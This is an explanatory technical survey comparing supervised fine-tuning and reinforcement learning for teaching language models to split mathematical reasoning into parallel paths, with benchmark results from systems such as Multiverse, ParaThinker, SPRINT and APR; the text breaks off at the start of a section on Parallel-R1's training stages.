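# Training models to reason in parallel: supervised fine-tuning on synthesised trajectories versus reinforcement learning

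## Parallel reasoning trajectories and the two ways of training on them

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. They do better on mathematics and similar problems when they write out their working before answering. More recently, researchers have trained models to split that working into several lines of reasoning that run in parallel, and then to merge the results. The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to predict, token by token, example texts that are already divided this way. In RL, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many systems use both, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

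### From one chain to several paths

A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The model writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then answers "5". The full text between a question and its final answer is a trajectory. On hard problems a trajectory can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and extra hardware does little to shorten the wait because the model has to write the tokens in order.

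In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) identify another weakness of a single chain, which they call tunnel vision. They took a small model's wrong solutions to competition problems, kept only the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of each, and had the same model continue from there. The model recovered less often when the flawed opening was longer.

A parallel trajectory splits into two or more paths, which the model writes independently and then merges. The following example shortens one from Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse*, where a problem requires the prime factors of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20):

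- Plan: find how often each prime divides 20!. Path 1 takes the prime 2, path 2 the prime 3, path 3 the prime 5.
- Path 1: 20/2, 20/4, 20/8 and 20/16, rounded down, give 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18.
- Path 2: 20/3 and 20/9, rounded down, give 6 + 2 = 8.
- Path 3: 20/5, which gives 4.
- Merge: the exponents of 2, 3 and 5 are 18, 8 and 4.

After the merge, the model continues as usual and may split again later. In the real training text, special markers open and close each part. When the model writes the marker that opens a parallel block, the software running the model starts one generation for each path and returns to the main text once the paths end.

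The formats differ in their details. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows only one level of splitting, while Yang and colleagues let a path split again. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses markers for the block, the paths and a summary, but has no separate plan.

### Saving time and raising accuracy

Each path in the factorisation does a necessary part of the job, but paths can also compete. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10 must be combined by basic arithmetic to make 24. One path tries to make 4 from 9, 9 and 10, so that it can multiply the result by 6, and fails. Another tries 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 and gets 24. A third tries 9 + 9 + 10 − 6 and gets 22. Only the second path contributes to the answer, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

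Zhang and colleagues call dividing a job into parts subtask parallelism and making competing attempts at it trial parallelism. Subtask parallelism mainly saves time, since the model does roughly the same amount of work but finishes sooner. Trial parallelism mainly raises accuracy, but some of the generated text doesn't help reach the answer. The distinction isn't exact, because a sequential model also tries ideas one after another, and running those attempts in parallel can save time too.

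Researchers also disagree about whether dividing a job or making competing attempts is more common. Yang and colleagues examined trajectories from DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, and found that about 79% of the parts that could run in parallel divided a job. For the same model, Zhang and colleagues put competing attempts at 68.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 73.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Differences in the problem sets may explain part of this disagreement, and differences in labelling probably explain another part. Yang and colleagues count working through separate cases as dividing a job, and counting it as competing attempts instead would make their split about even.

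The two purposes, speed and accuracy, need different measures. The usual measure of speed is token latency, the number of tokens that a model must write one after another, counting only the longest of the paths that run in parallel. For example, if a model writes a plan of 100 tokens, three parallel paths of 300, 500 and 400, and a merge of 100, it writes 1,400 tokens in total, but the token latency is 700. A system built for speed succeeds if latency falls while accuracy holds, whereas one built for accuracy may write many more tokens and still succeed, so comparing only their scores can mislead.

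### Voting over whole answers

An older method needs no training at all. Wang and colleagues sample a model several times on the same question, set the reasoning aside, and keep the most common final answer. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the choice is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples, this majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

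*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even when most samples are wrong, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If 12 of 40 samples give the correct answer, 18, and the other 28 are spread about evenly over ten other numbers, 18 wins. But if a model reaches one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, extra samples make that wrong answer more likely to win.

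The method also needs answers that a program can match against one another. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) points out that a majority vote is undefined for open-ended tasks, which have no single canonical answer. For example, two sound reports on the same subject are rarely identical.

The term "parallel thinking" has two meanings in this literature. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses it for sampling whole answers and aggregating them, while Zheng and colleagues use it for a model that learns to split its reasoning partway through a trajectory. With learned splitting, the paths share all the work done before the split, and the merge is itself a reasoning step that can combine parts of several paths.

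Wen and colleagues offer a fairly direct test of how much a learned merge adds over majority voting, because their model splits into separate paths right after the question, just as voting does. Across four mathematics benchmarks, it beat majority voting by an average of 4.3 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 2.0 points at 7 billion. These averages somewhat overstate the merge's advantage because they include runs with two paths, where a vote can only pick one at random when the answers differ. With eight paths, the advantage was 2.8 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger.

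### Keeping the paths apart

Paths are independent only if the model cannot read one while writing another. Most language models process text through attention. For each token, the model computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes the information stored at those places accordingly. An attention mask adds a number to each score first. Adding 0 changes nothing, while adding minus infinity brings the weight to zero, so that the earlier token becomes invisible. For a token at place $t$ in path $i$, Wen and colleagues set the mask for place $j$ to

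$$M_{t,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le t \text{ and } j \text{ lies in the question or in path } i, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Once the merge begins, the model can attend to the question, the full text of every path, and whatever it has written of the merge so far.

The position numbers have to change too. A model tracks word order by giving each token a position number, and if path 2 continued the count from the end of path 1, it could not start until path 1 had finished. Yang and colleagues start all paths at the same number and continue the count from the end of the longest path. If the shared text ends at position 100 and the paths are 50, 80 and 30 tokens long, each path starts at 101 and the merge starts at 181.

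Tokens from different paths now have the same position numbers, so the model may confuse them when it merges the paths. Wen and colleagues add a learned label to each path to distinguish them. Accuracy fell when they removed the labels, and fell further when they replaced the labels with a separate, distant range of position numbers for each path. They attribute the further drop to attention weakening over long positional distances.

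Lian and colleagues use a special attention mask only during training and leave the model's attention unchanged at inference. Their software sends each path to the model as a separate request, which contains the shared text but nothing from the other paths, and then joins the results.

Strictly isolating the paths from one another may not improve accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also trained a variant with ordinary attention, which lets information leak between paths. It averaged 48.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for the better of their two isolated variants. The training recipes also differed, so the attention mask may not explain the gap.

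### What each method adjusts

Let $q$ be a question, $o$ a trajectory of $|o|$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after the question and the earlier tokens. SFT takes example trajectories and minimises the average of

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

In a parallel trajectory, the attention mask determines which earlier tokens the model can use when predicting each token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the exact tokens of the example. It does not distinguish a decisive step from incidental wording, or a useful path from a pointless one.

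The examples often come from a teacher model, usually a stronger one, which writes new solutions or rewrites existing ones into the parallel format. Such data are off-policy, meaning they come from a source other than the model being trained. RL is on-policy because it trains the model on trajectories the model itself has just sampled, called rollouts.

The usual RL algorithm in this field is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout gets a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

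$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the six incorrect ones less strongly. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of it.

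If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL can therefore strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. A model that has never seen the markers for parallel paths is very unlikely to produce them by chance, so many RL recipes begin with a cold start, a short round of SFT that teaches the format.

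Some teams alter the formula. Lian and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation because they add a small speed bonus to the reward for right answers. When all the rollouts are right, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the small standard deviation would make a trivial gain in speed count as much as being right. In the example above, their version would give +0.75 and −0.25.

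*DeepSeekMath* treats both methods as the same kind of update, which raises or lowers each token's probability according to a weight. In SFT, the weight is always 1 and the text comes from the example set. In GRPO, leaving aside the drift penalty, the weight is the advantage and the model generates the text. SFT thus trains the model to copy every token of a given text, while RL changes the probabilities of texts the model could already write. Self-distillation falls between the two because it applies SFT to the model's own trajectories, after filtering out those with wrong answers or broken formats.

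RL is imprecise too, because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the right answer but includes a useless path, training reinforces that path as well.

### Benchmarks, scores and starting models

Four sources of problems recur in this research. The easiest is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes a typical one: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many does she sell altogether? Standard solutions take two to eight calculations.

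MATH is harder. It contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) grades by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Many papers test on MATH-500, a subset of 500 of these problems.

The other two come from competitions for American school students. AMC23 consists of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12. Students who do well in the AMC can go on to the AIME, which has 15 questions to be answered in three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA, which runs both competitions, describes AIME questions as much more difficult than AMC questions. There are two AIME papers a year, and *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) lists AIME24 as having 30 problems. Solving one more problem in a single run raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences on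 AIME24 mean little.

Researchers reduce the noise by sampling each problem several times. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, usually estimated as the average over 4 to 16 samples. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%, since $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. Pass@k shows what a model can solve in k attempts, but a user cannot benefit from this without a way to recognise the right answer among the k.

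Scores also depend heavily on the model that training starts from. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, and a thinking model has been trained to write long chains of thought before it answers.

Zheng and colleagues started from a base model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 2.9% on AIME24. Yang and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion, which scored 15.8%. Lian and colleagues started from a thinking model with 8 billion, which scored 78.3% before any parallel training. A ranking of the finished systems would largely reflect these starting points, so it is more informative to compare each system with a sequential model that had the same start and similar training.

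### Three points in dispute

Zheng and colleagues make three criticisms of SFT on synthesised trajectories, and there is a counterargument to each. They argue that the examples take a lot of resources to make, that the model learns to imitate surface patterns, and that what it learns does not carry over well to new problems.

SFT needs someone to produce and check the examples, but the training itself can be short. RL can work with fewer examples, but it has to generate several rollouts for every question, and most of them may be wrong.

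It is harder to tell whether a model is only imitating parallel reasoning. A model can write a plan, three paths and a merge in perfect format even though the paths repeat one another and the merge uses only one. The SFT loss does not penalise this if the training examples have the same flaws, nor does a reward for correct answers if the final answer is correct. A bonus for using the markers might even encourage it.

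Generalisation here means how well a model does on out-of-distribution problems, which differ from the training problems in rules, subject or difficulty. The argument for RL is that a model learns when splitting its reasoning helps by finding its own solutions, rather than just copying the form of splitting from examples. But RL starts from what the model can already do, and a teacher's examples can contain solutions the model would never have found by itself.

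## The case for supervised fine-tuning on synthesised trajectories

Supporters of SFT point out that although a model writes an ordinary chain of thought in one long sequence, much of it doesn't depend on the text just before it. A chain may work through three independent cases, or drop one approach and start another from scratch. On this view, a model that already reasons well only needs to learn a format for marking the independent parts, and a thousand or so rewritten examples may be enough to teach it.

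Yang and colleagues make this argument most fully, and their model Multiverse is the standard example. *ASPD* (2025) also builds on what it calls the intrinsic parallelism of sequential models. Other supporters of SFT care more about accuracy than speed, and train on several complete solutions to each problem instead of one solution cut into parts.

### Parallel structure in ordinary chains

Yang and colleagues examined s1K-1.1, a public set of 1,000 mathematics and science questions with long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They looked for places where several steps could run in parallel because none depended on another's result. Over 98% of the chains had at least one such place, and the average chain had about seven.

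These figures show how common the opportunities are, but not how much time they could save. A chain of 10,000 tokens counts as parallelisable even if the only independent parts are two short calculations.

The models rarely write such structures on request. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions with a detailed description of the permitted structures, explicit parallel blocks were about 90% rarer than the implicit ones had been. A classifier given models' internal states predicted where a parallelisable stretch would begin no better than chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that models produce these structures unconsciously, from patterns in their training text, and need examples to learn to use them deliberately.

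The prevalence of competing attempts complicates the argument, and it isn't peculiar to DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues studied nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that such attempts made up most of the parallelisable steps for seven of them on mathematics problems, and for all nine on Humanity's Last Exam. (Commercial models hide their full reasoning, so for those the researchers counted steps in summaries.)

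Competing attempts are harder to rewrite faithfully than subtasks. In a sequential chain, the model may have chosen the second attempt because of how the first failed. A rewriter can delete the words that reveal this, but a model that starts both attempts at once won't have that information when it chooses the second. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Multiverse's training data covers few genuinely parallel patterns because it comes from sequential chains.

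### Rewriting a chain in five steps

Multiverse's training examples come from an automated pipeline in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the s1K-1.1 chains. It follows five prompts:

1. **Summarise the chain as a tree.** Gemini breaks the chain into steps, splits the complex steps into substeps, and gives each a short description.
2. **Find the parallel groups.** It compares consecutive steps and marks those that could run together. In the chain about the factors of 20!, it puts some substeps of step 2 on separate paths, and it marks steps 4 and 5 as competing attempts.
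3. **Restructure the outline.** It encloses each parallel group in the special markers.
4. **Put the original text back.** It copies the detailed reasoning from the chain into the matching parts of the outline.
5. **Add plans and merges, and rewrite the paths.** It writes a plan before each set of paths and a conclusion after it. It also removes words that imply an order, such as "similarly" and "alternatively", and any reference to another path.

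The pipeline runs two automatic checks and regenerates any example that fails either one. After step 4, a content check rejects the new text if its edit distance ratio from the original, roughly the share of the text that has changed, is above 0.2. After step 5, a grammar check confirms that the markers follow the required format.

The content check runs before the final rewriting, and the grammar check covers only structure, so neither tests whether the finished paths are independent or whether each makes sense without the others.

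Yang and colleagues used the resulting 1,000 examples to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. They phased in the new format over eight passes through the data, starting with only the original sequential chains and ending with only the parallel versions. Training took three hours on eight GPUs.

### Equal accuracy and a modest gain in speed

To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers trained a second copy of the same model on the same data with the markers, plans and merges removed. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

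| | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.8 | 10.4 | 80.4 | 47.0 |
| Sequential SFT | 54.6 | 45.0 | 92.8 | 61.6 |
| Multiverse-32B | 53.8 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 60.7 |
| Multiverse's tokens per sequential step | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Both trained models scored almost 40 points higher than the starting model on AIME24, so the gain comes from the long chains of thought in the data, not from the parallel format. Each model leads on one AIME paper by 0.8 points, which is about a quarter of one problem. The parallel model is about a point behind on the other two benchmarks.

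The last row gives total tokens divided by token latency. At 1.15 to 1.18 tokens per step, the model finishes in 13% to 15% fewer sequential steps than it would need to write the same text one token at a time. The measured speed-up per token was similar, averaging 18.5% over the range that covers most answers. The paper's headline figure of a twofold speed-up applies only to unusually parallel answers.

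Multiverse was slightly more accurate when both models were limited to the same number of sequential steps, between 1,000 and 4,000. It scored 2.2 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 1.5 points higher on MATH-500 because it could fit more reasoning into the limit. This advantage disappears in the main results, where the models could use up to 32,000 tokens. Overall, the evidence supports equal accuracy with a modest gain in speed.

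The source of the chains also matters. Qwen3-8B scored 62.2% on AIME24 when Lian and colleagues trained it on Multiverse's 1,000 examples, and higher when they trained it on its own chains, lightly rewritten by GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the chains behind Multiverse's examples, is the stronger teacher, but GPT-5's rewrites kept Qwen3-8B's own reasoning and changed mainly its structure. A thousand rewritten examples may be enough to teach the format, but their content still has to suit the model being trained.

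### Alternating between planning and execution

Biju, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT*, reached a similar result with a different format. Their model alternates between the roles of planner and executor. The planner reads everything written so far and sets one or more independent tasks, which the executor carries out in parallel. The planner then reads the results and either sets more tasks or gives the final answer.

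The training data began as 6,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. After removing solutions with wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4o split each one into steps. Every step has a planning part, and most also have an execution part. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, listed which earlier steps each step depended on. Steps that depend on nothing go into stage 1, and every other step $S_i$ goes into stage

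$$s(S_i) = \max_{S_p \in \text{parents}(S_i)} \big( s(S_p) + \mathbb{1}[S_p \text{ has an execution part}] \big),$$

where the parents are the steps it depends on. A step therefore has to wait for any calculation it needs, but it can share a stage with a parent that contains only planning.

Suppose a solution has two independent calculations and a third step that combines them. The calculations go into stage 1 and the combination into stage 2, so the ratio of steps to stages is 1.5. The researchers discarded solutions with a ratio below 1.5, since these offered little parallelism to learn from, which left about 1,700.

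Researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, trained it on 1,700 rearranged solutions, and compared it with a copy trained on the same solutions in their original order. The training data included neither GPQA-Diamond nor Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number using four given numbers.

| | Accuracy, sequential SFT | Accuracy, SPRINT | Sequential tokens, sequential SFT | Sequential tokens, SPRINT |
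|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 92.5% | 2,880 | 2,440 |
| Countdown | 84.9% | 85.9% | 4,917 | 2,284 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.5% | 51.0% | 7,103 | 6,336 |

The accuracy gains are small (1.5 points on MATH-500 is seven or eight problems), but accuracy improves in all three cases. The saving in sequential tokens varies much more, from 11% on GPQA-Diamond to 54% on Countdown, where the model can try many combinations at once. This suggests that the benefit of a learned parallel format depends heavily on the task.

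Biju and colleagues also report that SPRINT's reduction in tokens on MATH-500 grows with length. SPRINT used 5% more tokens than the sequential model on problems where the latter needed fewer than 4,000, and 39% fewer where it needed over 8,000. This comparison probably exaggerates the trend because it groups problems by the sequential model's length. The top group therefore includes problems on which that model happened to produce unusually long outputs, and almost any other model would look shorter there.

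SPRINT takes fewer sequential steps only when compared with a model that has learned the same long solutions in sequence. It takes more than the 7B model it started from, which averaged only about 1,850 tokens on MATH-500. The researchers also counted tokens but did not measure running time. They note that the quality of the demonstrations limits how much parallelism SFT can teach, and suggest RL with a reward for low latency to overcome that limit.

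### Several complete solutions and a learned merge

Wen and colleagues aim for accuracy, so each of their training examples contains several complete solutions to a problem, followed by the answer. They collected 6,200 problems from public sets, and most of these problems already had more than one solution. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more solutions until every problem had six. The solutions were independent from the start, so no model had to find parallel structure hidden in a chain of reasoning.

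Each path opens with a numbered token, which the researchers intend to start a different line of reasoning. The model learns an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) for each one. During training, the researchers use two, four or six paths at a time and assign the numbered tokens at random. This lets them reserve more tokens than there are solutions, so ParaThinker can run eight paths after training on no more than six at a time.

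The model also has to learn to merge parallel paths. When the researchers pasted eight paths from the original 1.5B model into its context and asked it for an answer, its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 35.7%, compared with 49.2% for a single path. They attribute the drop to how the pasted text stretches the position numbers.

Wen and colleagues tested whether extra data explained ParaThinker's improvement by training the 1.5B model on the same solutions as separate sequential examples. Its average fell from 49.2% to 48.0%, and a majority vote over eight samples fell from 60.4% to 59.7%. The extra data alone therefore gave no gain, which isn't very surprising, since the model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The improvement must come from running several paths and merging them.

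The next table separates those two contributions, using averages over the same four benchmarks with up to 16,000 tokens per path.

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One path, original model | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| Majority vote over 8 paths, original model | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, 8 paths | 63.2% | 77.0% |
| Share of ParaThinker's gain that voting also achieves | 80% | 94% |

Most of the gain comes from extra sampling. Voting accounts for 11.2 of the 14.0 points gained by the 1.5B model and 9.0 of the 9.6 gained by the 7B model. Longer chains do not produce the same gain, since the original 1.5B model averaged only 49.8% with a single path of up to 128,000 tokens.

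The merge still seems useful for the smaller model when combined with voting. On AIME24, a plain vote over 16 paths scored 47.8%. Grouping 16 paths into four sets, merging each set and voting over the four merged answers scored 53.0%. Merging showed no such advantage for the larger model on AIME24, where ParaThinker and a plain vote both scored 68.8% with eight paths.

A learned merge might help most on open-ended tasks, where voting is impossible. Wen and colleagues leave those tasks to future work, so the best argument for their merge is still untested.

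### Making the paths differ

Extra paths help only if they differ. Assigning numbered tokens to solutions at random may not produce different paths, because a model that sees every token before every kind of solution during training doesn't learn to treat the tokens differently. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) instead uses the model's own predictions to match each token with a solution, a method called set supervised fine-tuning.

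They reserve six opening tokens and give each question four solutions. At each training step, they compute the SFT loss of every solution after every token, which makes 24 losses. They then choose the assignment $\sigma$ of solutions to tokens with the smallest total loss, never using a token twice:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{4} L\big(r^{(j)} \mid q, g^{(\sigma(j))}\big).$$

Here $r^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th solution, $g^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th opening token and $q$ is the question. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best of the 360 possible assignments without trying them all. To save time, the matching uses only the first 1,000 tokens of each solution. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on each solution placed after its matched token.

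As a smaller example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.9 after token 1 and 0.8 after token 2, while solution B has 1.0 after token 1 and 0.6 after token 2. Both have a lower loss after token 2, but the total loss is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 if B gets token 2 and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 if A does, so B gets token 2 and A gets token 1. Training then lowers the loss of these two pairs, so similar solutions are more likely to get the same tokens next time, and small initial differences can grow into distinct styles.

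Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 questions from s1K, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and an OpenAI open model. Two control models were trained on the same solutions. For one, the solutions were separate examples with randomly chosen tokens. For the other, each question's four solutions were kept together but matched to tokens at random.

| | AIME24, one answer | AIME25, one answer | AIME24, vote of 6 | AIME25, vote of 6 |
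|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 58.2% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Random matching | 61.8% | 55.1% | 73.0% | 67.6% |
| Best matching | 64.1% | 58.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

Best matching scores highest in every column. For single answers, though, random matching achieves at least half of best matching's improvement over ordinary SFT, so the choice of tokens can't explain all of it. For votes, where diversity should matter most, random matching is worse than ordinary SFT and best matching is better. This fits the researchers' explanation, although the margin on AIME24 is only 1.5 points.

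After random matching, all six tokens led to about the same accuracy and similar lengths of reasoning. After best matching, the lengths differed clearly, and in the same way on both AIME exams. The model scored around 65% on AIME24 with four of the tokens, while the other two led to shorter reasoning and lower scores. Some of this diversity may therefore be a difference in effort rather than approach. However, in a separate run with the same four sources for every question, one token came to match DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another Gemini's, which suggests that the tokens can also capture style.

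Jia and colleagues compare their random matching with ParaThinker's procedure. If the comparison holds, ParaThinker's numbered tokens do little to make its paths differ, and most of the variety comes from ordinary random sampling. The test used a different model and different data, so this evidence is indirect.

The method also helped outside the original setting. A 7B model trained this way on a public set of 93,000 mathematics questions scored 51.3% on AIME24, compared with 46.2% for ordinary SFT, though the gap on AIME25 was only 1.4 points. The 32B model did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unlike its training questions, scoring 38.9% against 32.3%.

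Unlike ParaThinker, this method teaches a model to produce varied paths but not to combine them. A program takes a majority vote over the final answers instead. Adding a short RL stage that adjusts only the choice of opening token raised single-answer accuracy by less than a point on both AIME exams.

### Models trained only with SFT in 2026

Researchers have continued to build parallel reasoners with SFT alone, including some for tasks outside mathematics. *MedVerse* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Multiverse approach to medical questions. Its pipeline finds chains of related concepts in a medical knowledge graph, a database of links between conditions, treatments and effects. A language model then turns these chains into a plan and writes the reasoning for each step. The pipeline produced 13,904 synthetic examples.

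The format is more flexible than Multiverse's because a step can wait for particular earlier steps instead of a whole block of paths. In one example about an overactive thyroid, one step covers potassium iodide and another covers a different iodine treatment. A later step needs both results to conclude that either treatment reduces blood flow to the gland.

The training raised the average accuracy of an 8B model on five medical tests from 35.3% to 44.2%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a sequential medical model of the same size trained with RL, averaged 42.7%, though it scored much higher on MedQA, with 72.4% against 66.4%. The two models also had different training data, so this is only a loose comparison between SFT and RL. A sequential model trained on MedVerse's own examples is a better control, and Chen and colleagues report a 2.4% gain over it. Answers also arrived 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast. Planning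 is still sequential and takes 39% of the running time, which limits further speed-up.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) drops the requirement that paths be independent. Its models write several streams at once, and each stream can read what the others have written up to the previous step. One stream might solve a problem while another checks the solution as it appears. Strong language models generate the training examples by writing the streams as a table, row by row, so that no stream can use text that doesn't exist yet.

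In a test of logical inference, a 4B model that solved and checked at the same time scored 65.6%, compared with 65.2% for one that solved first and checked afterwards. Its total output was 11% shorter, but its delay was 41% lower. This reduction in delay is larger than Multiverse's, and it comes from overlapping two stages that Multiverse would have to run in order, because checking depends on the solution. These streams aren't strictly parallel trajectories, but they suggest that isolating the paths completely can add delay.

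Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct update on Multiverse, because they report their 8B model's results both before and after RL. They took 964 parallel trajectories from Lian and colleagues, labelled each parallel part as subtasks or competing attempts, and added extra attempts. After SFT alone, the model averaged 82.2% over AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500 and an AMC set. Lian and colleagues' system, which was also trained with RL, averaged 81.0%, though it did better on AIME24. The SFT model used parallel paths in 69.3% of its answers and wrote 1.27 tokens per sequential step, while Multiverse wrote 1.16 in the same comparison. RL then raised the model's average to as much as 84.7%.

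*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) gives SFT a smaller role, using it only as a cold start. The model learns the markers from synthesised solutions to GSM8K's easy problems, and the rest of its training is RL on harder problems.

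## The case for reinforcement learning

Supporters of RL object that a model trained on rewritten chains learns only the ways of splitting the reasoning that the rewriter put there. Zheng and colleagues call this behavioural cloning, because the model reproduces patterns from its examples without learning when a split is worth making. They argue that the Multiverse approach, which turns one long chain into a parallel version with the same content, can save time but gives the model no new ways to reason.

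Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own ways of splitting its reasoning into parallel threads and reinforces those that lead to right answers. Much of the public evidence for this approach comes from two systems built in 2025: Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR), which solves a number puzzle, and Zheng and colleagues' Parallel-R1, which solves competition mathematics.

### Learning to search more widely

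*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested APR on Countdown, the puzzle on which SPRINT made its largest saving. In this version, the model must reach a target using each of four numbers exactly once. Given 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, one solution is (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

The model writes a main thread and can start several child threads at any point. Each child receives only a short message about the part of the search it should explore. When it finishes, it returns a solution if it has found one and discards its dead ends. Each thread has its own limit of 4,096 tokens, so a model that splits its search can search much further than one that must fit it into a single chain.

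Pan and colleagues trained a very small model, with 228 million parameters, from scratch on the recorded steps of an ordinary search program working through 500,000 puzzles. The program had no good rule for when to split the search into parallel branches, so it split at random about 10% of the time. To find a better policy, the researchers then ran 150 steps of GRPO, an RL algorithm, with a reward for correct solutions. For comparison, they trained a sequential model in the same two stages, using records of a search without splits.

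| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential search | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| APR | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| APR, told to use ten child threads | 83.2% | 83.3% |

APR had most of its advantage before RL began. SFT on parallel examples gave 18.2 points more than SFT on sequential ones, and RL then added 7.9.

The last row shows where those 7.9 points came from. After RL, the model started 8.2 child threads on average instead of 6.1, and it wrote 52.5% more text in total. Pan and colleagues could also set the number of threads directly, because they had included that number in the training examples. When they asked for ten, the SFT model scored 83.2% and RL added almost nothing. RL had taught the model to do more searching, but hardly to search any better. (With more randomness in the sampling, RL did add 1.8 points at ten threads.)

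This is still a real use for RL, since the model found a good setting without anyone choosing it. But on Countdown, that setting was to use nearly as many threads as possible. Learning from rewards should matter more on tasks where the right number of paths varies from problem to problem, which Countdown doesn't test.

### Easy examples for a hard task

A search program can't write solutions to competition mathematics, so Zheng and colleagues needed another source of examples for their cold start. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, a detailed description of the parallel format and asked it to solve two sets of problems. It produced valid parallel trajectories for 83.7% of 7,472 GSM8K problems, but for none of the 17,916 harder mathematics problems in DAPO, a set widely used for RL.

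The researchers concluded that examples should come from easy problems and teach only the format. The model would then learn through RL how to use that format on hard problems. This approach replaces Multiverse's five-step pipeline with one prompt and a filter that checks that every opening marker has a matching closing marker in the right order.

This finding covers only one fairly small model and one prompt, and "valid" refers to the markers, not to the quality of the paths. Yang and colleagues did obtain parallel trajectories for hard problems by having a stronger model rewrite existing solutions in stages. Such examples can therefore be made, and the dispute is about whether they are worth the effort.

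### Three stages of training

Parallel-R1 starts from Qwen3-4B-Base and goes through three stages.

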